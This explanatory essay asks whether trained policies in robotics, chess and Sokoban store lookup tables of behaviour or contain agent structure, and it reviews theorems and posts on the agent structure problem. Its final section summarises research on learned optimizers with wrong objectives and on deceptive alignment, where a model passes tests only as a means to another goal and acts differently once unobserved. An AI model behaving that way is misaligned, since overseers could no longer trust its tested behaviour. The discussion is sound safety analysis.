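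When the researchers put the cup between training positions, the policy almost exactly repeated one of the neighbouring demonstrations rather than blending them. The score also stayed close to 1 when they added strange objects to the scene, or even replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog. Unfamiliar images mostly produced the same one or two sequences, much like a lookup table's default action. The policy also seemed to need memorization to move accurately. When the researchers stopped training at the point where the network did best on held-out demonstrations, its movements were still inaccurate on its training examples.

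He and colleagues then built an explicit table, the Action Lookup Table (ALT):

1. An encoder turns the camera views, and optionally the gripper's position, into a short code. Its training pulls together the codes for two altered copies of the same moment and pushes apart the codes for different moments.
2. The table stores a code for every moment of every demonstration, with a pointer to the movements that followed.
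3. The robot encodes what it currently sees, finds the closest stored code and repeats those movements. If no code is close enough, it raises a warning and does something safe instead.

ALT and the diffusion policy both grasped the cup from all 30 training positions. ALT chose its movements in about 0.009 seconds and took up 45.5 MB, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy. A simpler table that compared raw pixels also picked the right demonstration every time, but completed the task in only 63.3% of cases.

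Equal success doesn't show that the two policies work the same way inside, as Block would point out. The similarity scores are better evidence because they compare the movements themselves, including in scenes where blending would have been natural. But they measure only recall, so a useless movement can score 1. The direct comparison of success also covered only one small task, at positions from the training data. Unlike the network, the table grows with every demonstration, and He and colleagues write in a later version that ALT probably won't scale to large datasets.

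Policies trained on few demonstrations don't always rely on recall. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the conference version of the same study, compares three policies trained on the same data. ACT blended demonstrated movements but performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, which had already been trained on much other data, also blended movements and performed well, though the researchers' conference slides describe its behaviour in unfamiliar scenes as a mixture of blending and memorization.

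*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the success of diffusion policies to computing an action in several steps and supervising the intermediate steps during training. Both explanations could be true, since a network could use those steps to arrive at a stored movement.

### Moving the salad dressing

Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which build on a network already trained on images and text and take a written instruction as input. LIBERO, a widely used test for them, involves household tasks for a simulated robot arm, with 50 demonstrations of each task for training. The test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes, and several models succeed more than 95% of the time.

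Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the scenes in *LIBERO-PRO*. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers swapped the bottle for alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". Two of the three models they tested, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded after objects had changed places. The third, π0.5, reached at best a 38% success rate on one group of tasks.

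A program that only looks up demonstrations can do well on the original test without any training. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations. Their program finds the 13 moments most like the present one, each from a different demonstration, and averages the movements that followed, giving closer matches more weight. It succeeded 91.7% of the time, while nine published models scored between 71.9% and 97.7%.

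On LIBERO-Plus, which varies things such as camera angle, lighting and wording, the program scored 82.4% and beat seven of the nine models. These changes mostly leave the required movements the same, which suits a program that stores movements. Grachev and colleagues also found that all the models they could compare stayed closer to a training demonstration than new human demonstrations did. This suggests that the models rely heavily on the demonstrated movements, but they might instead have learned a smooth rule that produces movements close to the demonstrations.

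The retrieval program's results also suggest why the robot could ignore nonsense. On the group of tasks that includes the salad dressing, the program succeeded 99.6% of the time even without the instruction, because the objects on the table identify the task. Training on that group therefore does little to teach a policy to use the instruction. On another group, where the tasks share a scene, removing the instruction cut the program's success rate from 97.6% to 8.8%.

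Some of the failures on LIBERO-PRO may come from the test itself. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) explains that the test's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A robot could therefore receive the old instruction and fail for not doing the new task. The paper cites an independent check in which π0.5's success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction. Wrong instructions don't explain the failures when objects moved, because the instruction was still correct in those cases.

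Singh and Kanjilal also trained a policy that does much better when objects move. They generated 132,610 successful runs from the LIBERO demonstrations, nearly all with the objects and furniture in new places. They gave the policy a list of objects and their positions, which a separate network reads from the camera image. When objects swapped places, this policy succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 21% for π0.5. When only the target moved, 28 cm along one side of the table, it succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for π0.5.

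To check that the policy used the list, they shuffled the positions in it but left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though a memorized movement would still have worked there. So the policy computes its movements from the object positions in the list, just as B computes its moves from the goal's position. The researchers changed the training data and the inputs together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

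A more robust policy may still handle rearranged scenes poorly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that reached 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus after training on the official demonstrations, but its method was not enough on its own to handle changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements.

### Chess without an explicit search

Most chess games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, so a policy can't rely on familiar positions for long. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) chose chess for that reason in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million games and used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave about 15 billion estimates. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the best one, without searching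 through possible replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the site Lichess.

The network had no entries for the new positions, so it can't have looked up their values as an endgame tablebase does. It could still have relied on the most similar position in its training data, as the retrieval program does with robot scenes. That seems unlikely to produce grandmaster play, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning attack into a losing one. Also, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could hold only about a billion bits, less than a tenth of a bit for each estimate it trained on, so it must have found patterns that many positions share.

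Those patterns could still be a huge collection of heuristics. Stockfish did the planning behind the training data, and the network learned to approximate the results, which is what "amortized" means in the title. This resembles McDermott's conversion, in which a program computes its answers ahead of time, except that the network must also answer in positions for which no answer was computed. But a network that runs without a search program may still look ahead internally.

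### Looking ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested Leela Chess Zero for learned look-ahead. Leela normally combines a network with a search program, but they studied the network alone. They used tactical puzzles that Leela solves, that have a single best line of play, and that are hard to solve without considering later moves.

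"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports three kinds of evidence that a network trained to choose chess moves looks ahead. The first experiment ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution. It then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the second run into the first and measured how much less the network favoured the right move. The effect was unusually large for the squares where later moves in the solution would land. The second experiment disabled attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions (here, the squares of the board), and found that some heads carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In the third, a simple probe of the network's internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

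The usual doubts about probes apply here. The squares might also matter because they belong to a familiar tactical pattern, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, rather than because the network has followed the moves. The interventions make this less likely, since they show that information about later moves affects the choice of the first. But Jenner and colleagues don't describe the algorithm. They traced only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several, which is what people usually mean by search. Because of how they chose the puzzles, the results also don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

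In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the chess network Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the right move partway through its computation but then outputs another. The look-ahead still works on these puzzles, but learned preferences for other moves override it. A wrong move therefore isn't good evidence that a policy failed to look ahead.

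### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The agent that forms a new route when a wall appears, from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, learned the game by trial and error. "Model-free" means that its designers gave it neither a model of how the puzzle changes nor a procedure for planning. But it can run the same layers several times before each move, which gives it more computation for choosing that move.

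The researchers trained probes on the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square of the maze, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Together, these predictions give a route for the agent and a route for each box. To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers wrote different ones into its activity, such as a long route where a short one was available. The agent then followed the new routes.

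The probes are linear, so they are too simple to have solved the puzzles themselves. It is harder to rule out that the agent's activity only records a habit of taking such routes, but the agent does better when it gets extra computation before it moves, and a habit would not benefit from that. The ability to use extra computation appeared at about the same point in training as the plans. The plans also form in a way that resembles a search working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, on several parts of the maze at once.

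This case is the closest of these to policy C, which searches its map before it moves, but the match isn't complete. Every Sokoban puzzle has the same goal, so the experiments don't show whether the agent could use what it has learned about boxes and walls for anything else. The same is true of Leela, whose only goal is to win. Both policies represent future events and use those representations to choose moves, but nobody has shown that either has a general model of its task that can serve several goals.

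### What the training demanded

| Policy | Situations in training | Goals | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Brute | One start, no chance events | One per game | Follows a stored sequence |
| Diffusion policy | 30 cup positions, one demonstration each | One | Repeats demonstrated movements |
| LIBERO models | 50 demonstrations per task in nearly the same layout | Many, often obvious from the scene | Stay near the demonstrations, mostly fail when objects move |
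| Singh and Kanjilal's policy | 132,610 runs in varied layouts | Many | Follows the objects' positions |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Positions from 10 million games | One | Rates new positions without a search program |
| Leela | Positions from games against itself | One | Represents and uses later moves |
| Sokoban agent | Many different mazes | One | Forms plans and follows them |

The policies that store more had less varied training, as we would expect if training finds whatever is enough to do the task. But these policies also differ in design, in size and in how researchers examined them. For example, nobody has applied the Sokoban experiment's methods to the LIBERO models in the table, so we can't yet conclude that those models contain no plans.

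Comparisons that change only the training are more convincing. Machado and colleagues describe an Atari learner that earlier researchers had trained with and without random disturbances. The version trained without them scored higher in games without randomness but did significantly worse when mild randomness was added. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports that a robot policy's success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 73.1% to 82.7% when its training data included altered scenes and the number of training steps stayed the same. He and colleagues trained a small diffusion network on points from a star's outline, and it reproduced the training points when there were 20 of them but drew the whole star when there were 100,000.

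Adding demonstrations doesn't always add variety. Grachev and colleagues' retrieval program succeeded 91.7% of the time with all the demonstrations and 77.4% with a tenth of them. Extra demonstrations in the same layout therefore make a store of movements work better, but they don't make a policy more likely to learn a rule. Singh and Kanjilal's runs all came from the original demonstrations, but a fixed movement would have failed in most of them because the objects had moved.

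The number of goals seems to matter less than the theorems about world models might suggest. Leela and the Sokoban agent each learned to look ahead with only one goal. Their training required them to choose well in new positions, where the right move depends on what happens several moves later. The cup task and most LIBERO tasks don't require this, since a robot can usually succeed by repeating the demonstrated movements without predicting anything.

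## Whether ruling out a lookup table shows an agent

Researchers know that the Sokoban agent plans because they found its plans inside it and rewrote them. The agent structure problem is whether behaviour alone could have shown this. A policy has agent structure if it contains a model of the world, a process that plans with the model, and a representation of the goals it plans for. Policy C has simple versions of all three in its map, its search and the goal square it receives. Several of the tests so far can show that a policy isn't a lookup table, but the policy may still have none of these parts.

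### Where the agent might be

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A giant lookup table looks like a counterexample, since it could copy an agent's every action. Garrabrant therefore conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. The last option covers Yudkowsky's case of someone who picks a humanlike table out of an enormous bin of random ones.

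Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent can produce would make the conjecture trivially true. Garrabrant wanted definitions that made it both true and useful, but mostly doubted that they exist. One commenter raised the Sphex wasp, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp has an agent in its history only if evolution counts as one. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution, perhaps as a weak case.

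Predicting a policy's behaviour depends partly on whether the policy is itself an agent or was only copied from one. A lookup table copied from an agent can't respond to a wall built later. It can still do harm, because a table copied from a malicious agent takes the same malicious actions wherever it has entries.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) conjectures that a system very likely has an internal world model and a search process if it robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. The search process need not try every action, but it must be a separate component that accepts a wide range of goals, returns a plan for each, and has almost no other contact with the rest of the system. Wentworth does not count proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, such as the good regulator theorem. By that standard,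 the theorem of Richens and colleagues wouldn't count either.

The answer depends a lot on what "robustly" means. In the comments, Alex Flint listed things that affect distant parts of the world without planning, such as a virus that makes a whole population cough, or a program that takes over computers through a single security flaw. Adam Jermyn replied that the program works only until someone fixes the flaw, and the virus only until people become immune, whereas a planner could look for another way. Thane Ruthenis suggested imagining a thermostat that keeps a room warm while a hostile civilization tries to cool it. It is hard to see how the thermostat could do that without predicting what its opponents will try.

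Flint's other objection is harder to answer. An agent could start with a rough plan and improve it a little at a time. For each improvement, it would sample several possible models of the world and give more weight to those that fit its observations. It should eventually reach the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like and then plans. But it would never store its overall picture of the world, so nobody could find a separate world model in its memory.

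Flint grants that this agent generally needs more computation, so separate parts might still be the most efficient design. Another of Flint's examples suggests the same. A factory builds robots, keeps the designs that did best each day and builds more like them. It has no obvious world model. To speed it up, engineers train a predictor of how well each design would do and search for designs that the predictor rates highly. The factory now has a clear model and a clear planning process. If the need for speed typically leads to this structure, a theorem about agent structure will need to assume limited computing time as well as good behaviour.

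### Altair's programme

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, from April 2024, sets out what such a theorem might look like:

1. Choose a class of environments, meaning the different worlds a policy might face, and a class of policies that includes tables, agents and everything in between.
2. Run every policy in every environment for t steps, and give each policy one score for its performance across all of them.
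3. Keep the policies whose score is within some gap g of the ideal and whose description length is at most d.
4. Measure how much agent structure the remaining policies have, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent.

The hoped-for result is a function f such that, for every remaining policy,

agent structure ≥ f(g, t, d)

Ideally, f would approach 1 as the gap shrinks, the run gets longer and the length limit tightens. Someone could then use a network's size, how long it ran and how well it did to calculate the least agent structure it must have.

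The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables, which need an entry for every sequence of observations and so soon become far longer than an agent's program. Harwood's bound in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* is one attempt to make this filter exact. Altair never sets the limit below the length of an actual agent, because no very short program performs well.

This is a research programme and not yet a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined. For example, Altair specifies that "agent structure" takes a policy and returns a number, but gives no way to calculate the number. Until someone does, the inequality can't be tested, and f = 0 satisfies it trivially. Dovetail, the group that works on the problem, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair also allows that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure, and would find a proof of that equally exciting. Wentworth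 thinks a disproof would be harder, because it has to cover every framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a proof needs only one.

Newer theorems have made progress on what a policy must know, which is easier to define than how that knowledge is organised. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that a policy does well on average over a set of prediction tasks. Suppose a walker sees one of two equally common signs and later has to bet on whether a passage is open. The passage is open 90% of the time after one sign and 10% after the other. If the walker's memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way, so its average chance of winning is 50%, which is 44% below the best possible 90%. A walker that does better must remember which sign it saw. But as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that a policy must remember distinctions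 that its goals never test.

*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) calculates how much an observer learns about an environment from seeing an optimal policy for it. If every way the environment could work was equally likely beforehand, the observer learns n log₂ m bits for n states and m actions. For a single goal on a ten-by-ten grid with four moves, that is 200 bits, the length of a table with one move per square. The paper makes no claim about what form the information takes inside the policy.

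### A theorem about finite machines

Altair mentions a second way to exclude tables, which is to enlarge the class of environments until any finite table runs out of entries. Winter Cross, a mathematician doing research with Dovetail, made this precise in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026).

The environment grows in stages, each containing all the earlier ones. For the walker, stage n could be a set of separate open grids, from one by one up to n by n. A policy's score at a stage is the sum of its chances of success over every possible pair of start and goal.

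A table has finitely many entries, and each entry specifies a start and a goal, so the entries cover some finite number K of journeys. The table can score at most 1 on each of these. On any other journey it never finds an entry, so it takes its default action at every step and scores exactly what a policy that always took that action would score. Therefore, at every stage,

table's score ≤ K + score of always taking the default action

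K stays the same as the environment grows. A walker that always steps right completes 450 of the 9,900 journeys between different squares on a ten-by-ten grid, and 495,000 of about 100 million on a hundred-by-hundred grid. Policy B completes them all, so its lead over any default action grows without limit, and no table of fixed size can match it as the grid grows.

This part of the proof concerns only behaviour. To reach the inside, Cross assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads its input (the goal and everything observed so far) one symbol at a time and changes state after each symbol. Every state has an action attached, and the machine takes the action of the state it ends in. The argument continues as follows:

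1. Suppose only one action had infinitely many inputs that lead to it. The policy would then be a table, with that action as the default and the finitely many other inputs as entries.
2. A policy that outgrows every default action isn't a table, so at least two of its actions have infinitely many inputs each.
3. Infinitely many inputs must include some with more symbols than the machine has states. While reading one of these, the machine has to return to a state it has already been in, so it goes round a loop.
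4. The machine therefore has a loop on the way to each of the two actions.

The smallest interesting example has two states and reads strings of 0s and 1s, starting in state P:

| State | Action | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Left | P | Q |
| Q | Right | P | Q |

On the input 0110 it goes through P, Q, Q and P, and moves left. Each state has a loop back to itself, and together they sort inputs of any length by their last symbol. An automaton that stored the same answers as a branching tree, for inputs of up to ten symbols, would need 2,048 states, including one for the default action. Every loop in such a tree leads only to the default. (The two loops in the theorem may share states. If a machine switches between two states at every symbol, the same ring serves both actions, and we have to count it once for each.)

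So a robust automaton has to use something that infinitely many of its inputs have in common, rather than treat them as unrelated items. Cross says that this is still a long way from an agent. If 0 means "too cold", 1 means "warm enough", and the actions are to turn the heating on or off, the two-state machine in the example is a thermostat. The theorem therefore guarantees no more structure than a thermostat has.

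It is also hard to apply, because no one can observe a lead that grows forever. But if we know a program is too short to hold more than K entries, a lead of more than K over every default action shows that the program isn't a table.

### Policies that are neither

A walker that keeps to the left-hand wall of a maze needs only one short rule: turn left if possible, otherwise go straight, otherwise turn right, otherwise turn back. The rule is far too short to be a lookup table, and it works in new loop-free mazes of any size. But the walker isn't an agent either, since it would follow the same route if the exit were somewhere else.

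Altair uses this example to argue for a varied class of environments. In a maze with loops, a wall-follower may circle the same block of walls forever. But a somewhat longer set of instructions, which has the walker chalk each passage it uses, can handle loops too. Each new kind of environment might need only one more heuristic. At some point, an agent that works out what to do may become shorter than the list of heuristics, and the length limit would then favour the agent. Finding that point, if it exists, is the hard part of the agent structure problem, and neither Altair's filters nor Cross's theorem does so.

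A biological example is the bacterium E. coli, which swims towards sugar by moving in a straight line, then tumbling to face a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar is getting more concentrated. This works in pools that no bacterium has visited. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth says that the actual models of E. coli are simple dynamical systems with an occasional feedback loop. Nobody knows how to get from those models to the goals and world models that people attribute to the cell. Even though we know the bacterium's mechanism well, we can't say how much agent structure it has, so we are a long way from measuring that in a neural network.

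### A table whose entries are circuits

The March 2026 post *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* describes a language model as a vast collection of short computations, and it also places these models between lookup tables and agents. Its writer would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would be almost uncontrollable.

A table of circuits is a collection of heuristics with a mechanism for choosing among them. It isn't a lookup table in the strict sense. Each circuit can cover countless inputs, so the whole collection fits inside a network, and a limit on description length doesn't rule it out.

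A network has a fixed number of layers, so each circuit can take only a limited number of sequential steps. The mechanism that selects the circuits must take even fewer steps, so it relies on features of a problem that the network can detect in parallel. The post's writer sees signs of this in how models approach hard problems. They often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to construct a new one. Their misbehaviour in tests also looked opportunistic to the writer, like another strategy to try rather than part of a larger plan.

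This is the post's reason for hoping that safety training could deal with bad circuits one by one. Circuits this shallow may be too simple to be dangerously misaligned, and the post's guess is that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion (10¹⁵) circuits. If so, thorough enough training could check nearly all of them, and alignment would mostly depend on using enough computation.

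The guess, which the post calls extremely speculative, is probably much too high. It assumes that a network can compute more functions than it has neurons by having functions share neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m parameters. Ignoring constant factors, a trillion parameters would allow about 30 billion features. The comparison is rough because one of the post's circuits may not correspond to one feature, but having fewer circuits would make it easier to check them all.

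Commenters on the post raised several objections, including one to the idea that a model passes only around ten bits of information from one token to the next. A transformer's attention heads let later positions directly read the internal results of earlier ones, as long as those results come from earlier layers. This can carry much more than ten bits, though the number of layers limits how many of these steps can be chained together.

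Written reasoning removes even that limit, because the computation for each new token starts again at the first layer. The March 2026 post *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking* argues that language models are too wide and not deep enough, and this argument met the same reply. The post also predicts that progress will level off under current methods. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 count against that prediction, unless they were due to long reasoning.

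Long chains also weaken the argument about safety. A single logic gate is as shallow as a circuit can be, and calling one dangerous makes no sense, but enough gates wired together can run any program. Checking circuits one by one therefore misses most of what could go wrong. Thirty billion circuits form about 4.5×10²⁰ pairs, and checking the pairs alone would take 14,000 years at a billion checks a second.

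Another commenter asked what it would mean for a circuit that adds two numbers or recalls a fact to be aligned, and thought the post made large leaps from a vague model. That criticism seems right, since the post describes no experiment that isolated such circuits or removed a harmful one. Shallow circuits could also together make up a world model, much as many local rules seem to produce the Othello network's representation of the board.

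### What to expect in untested situations

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain why the difference between heuristics and agents matters for safety. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, policy C is an optimizer and policy B isn't. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Plants follow heuristics that evolution selected, but humans also search for ways to reach their goals, and so do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers or deciding not to have children.

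When training produces an optimizer, its objective may differ from the one the trainers used. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. Aiming for doors and aiming for red things earn the same reward in these mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may skilfully navigate to the red objects.

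A simple heuristic such as "step towards anything red" would make the same mistake, so going to the wrong object doesn't show that a policy is an optimizer. The heuristic gets stuck behind the first wall in its way, as B did, while an optimizer finds a way round. If the wall is there to keep the policy away from something, getting stuck makes B safer. A lookup table's mistakes are limited in another way, because it can only take its default action in situations it has no entry for.

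This affects how far developers can rely on checking behaviour case by case. Someone could read all of Policy A's 10,000 entries and its one default action in a few days, but testers can only sample a large policy. If they find no failures in 10,000 randomly chosen cases, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system that handles a billion requests a day could still fail up to 300,000 times a day. That may be acceptable for mild failures, which developers can correct as users report them, but not for a failure that would be catastrophic even once.

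The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the policy will meet. Testing an agent only in mazes with red doors won't show what it does when the doors are blue, however many mazes are used. Testers can add blue doors if they think of it, and such additions could help a lot if the policy is a collection of separate heuristics, because each failure tends to affect only a narrow set of situations. If the policy is an optimizer, one wrong objective can affect its choices everywhere, including in situations nobody thought to test.

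Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case, which they call deceptive alignment, where more testing might not help at all. An optimizer could learn what its trainers reward and pursue it only as a means to some other objective. It would pass tests for as long as passing served that objective, so its good behaviour in a test would be poor evidence of what it would do once it could tell that testing was over. A lookup table could also contain rare harmful entries that tests miss, but it wouldn't find new ways to pass a test it had no entry for.

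Agent structure would also help with safety if its parts were as separate as Wentworth expects. Changing nine bits of C's map corrected thousands of journeys at once, and anyone who could read C's goal would know where it was heading on any map. A wrong objective stored in one place might be equally easy to find and correct. A planner like Flint's, which mixes its model and its planning together, could be just as capable but would have no single place to look for the objective.
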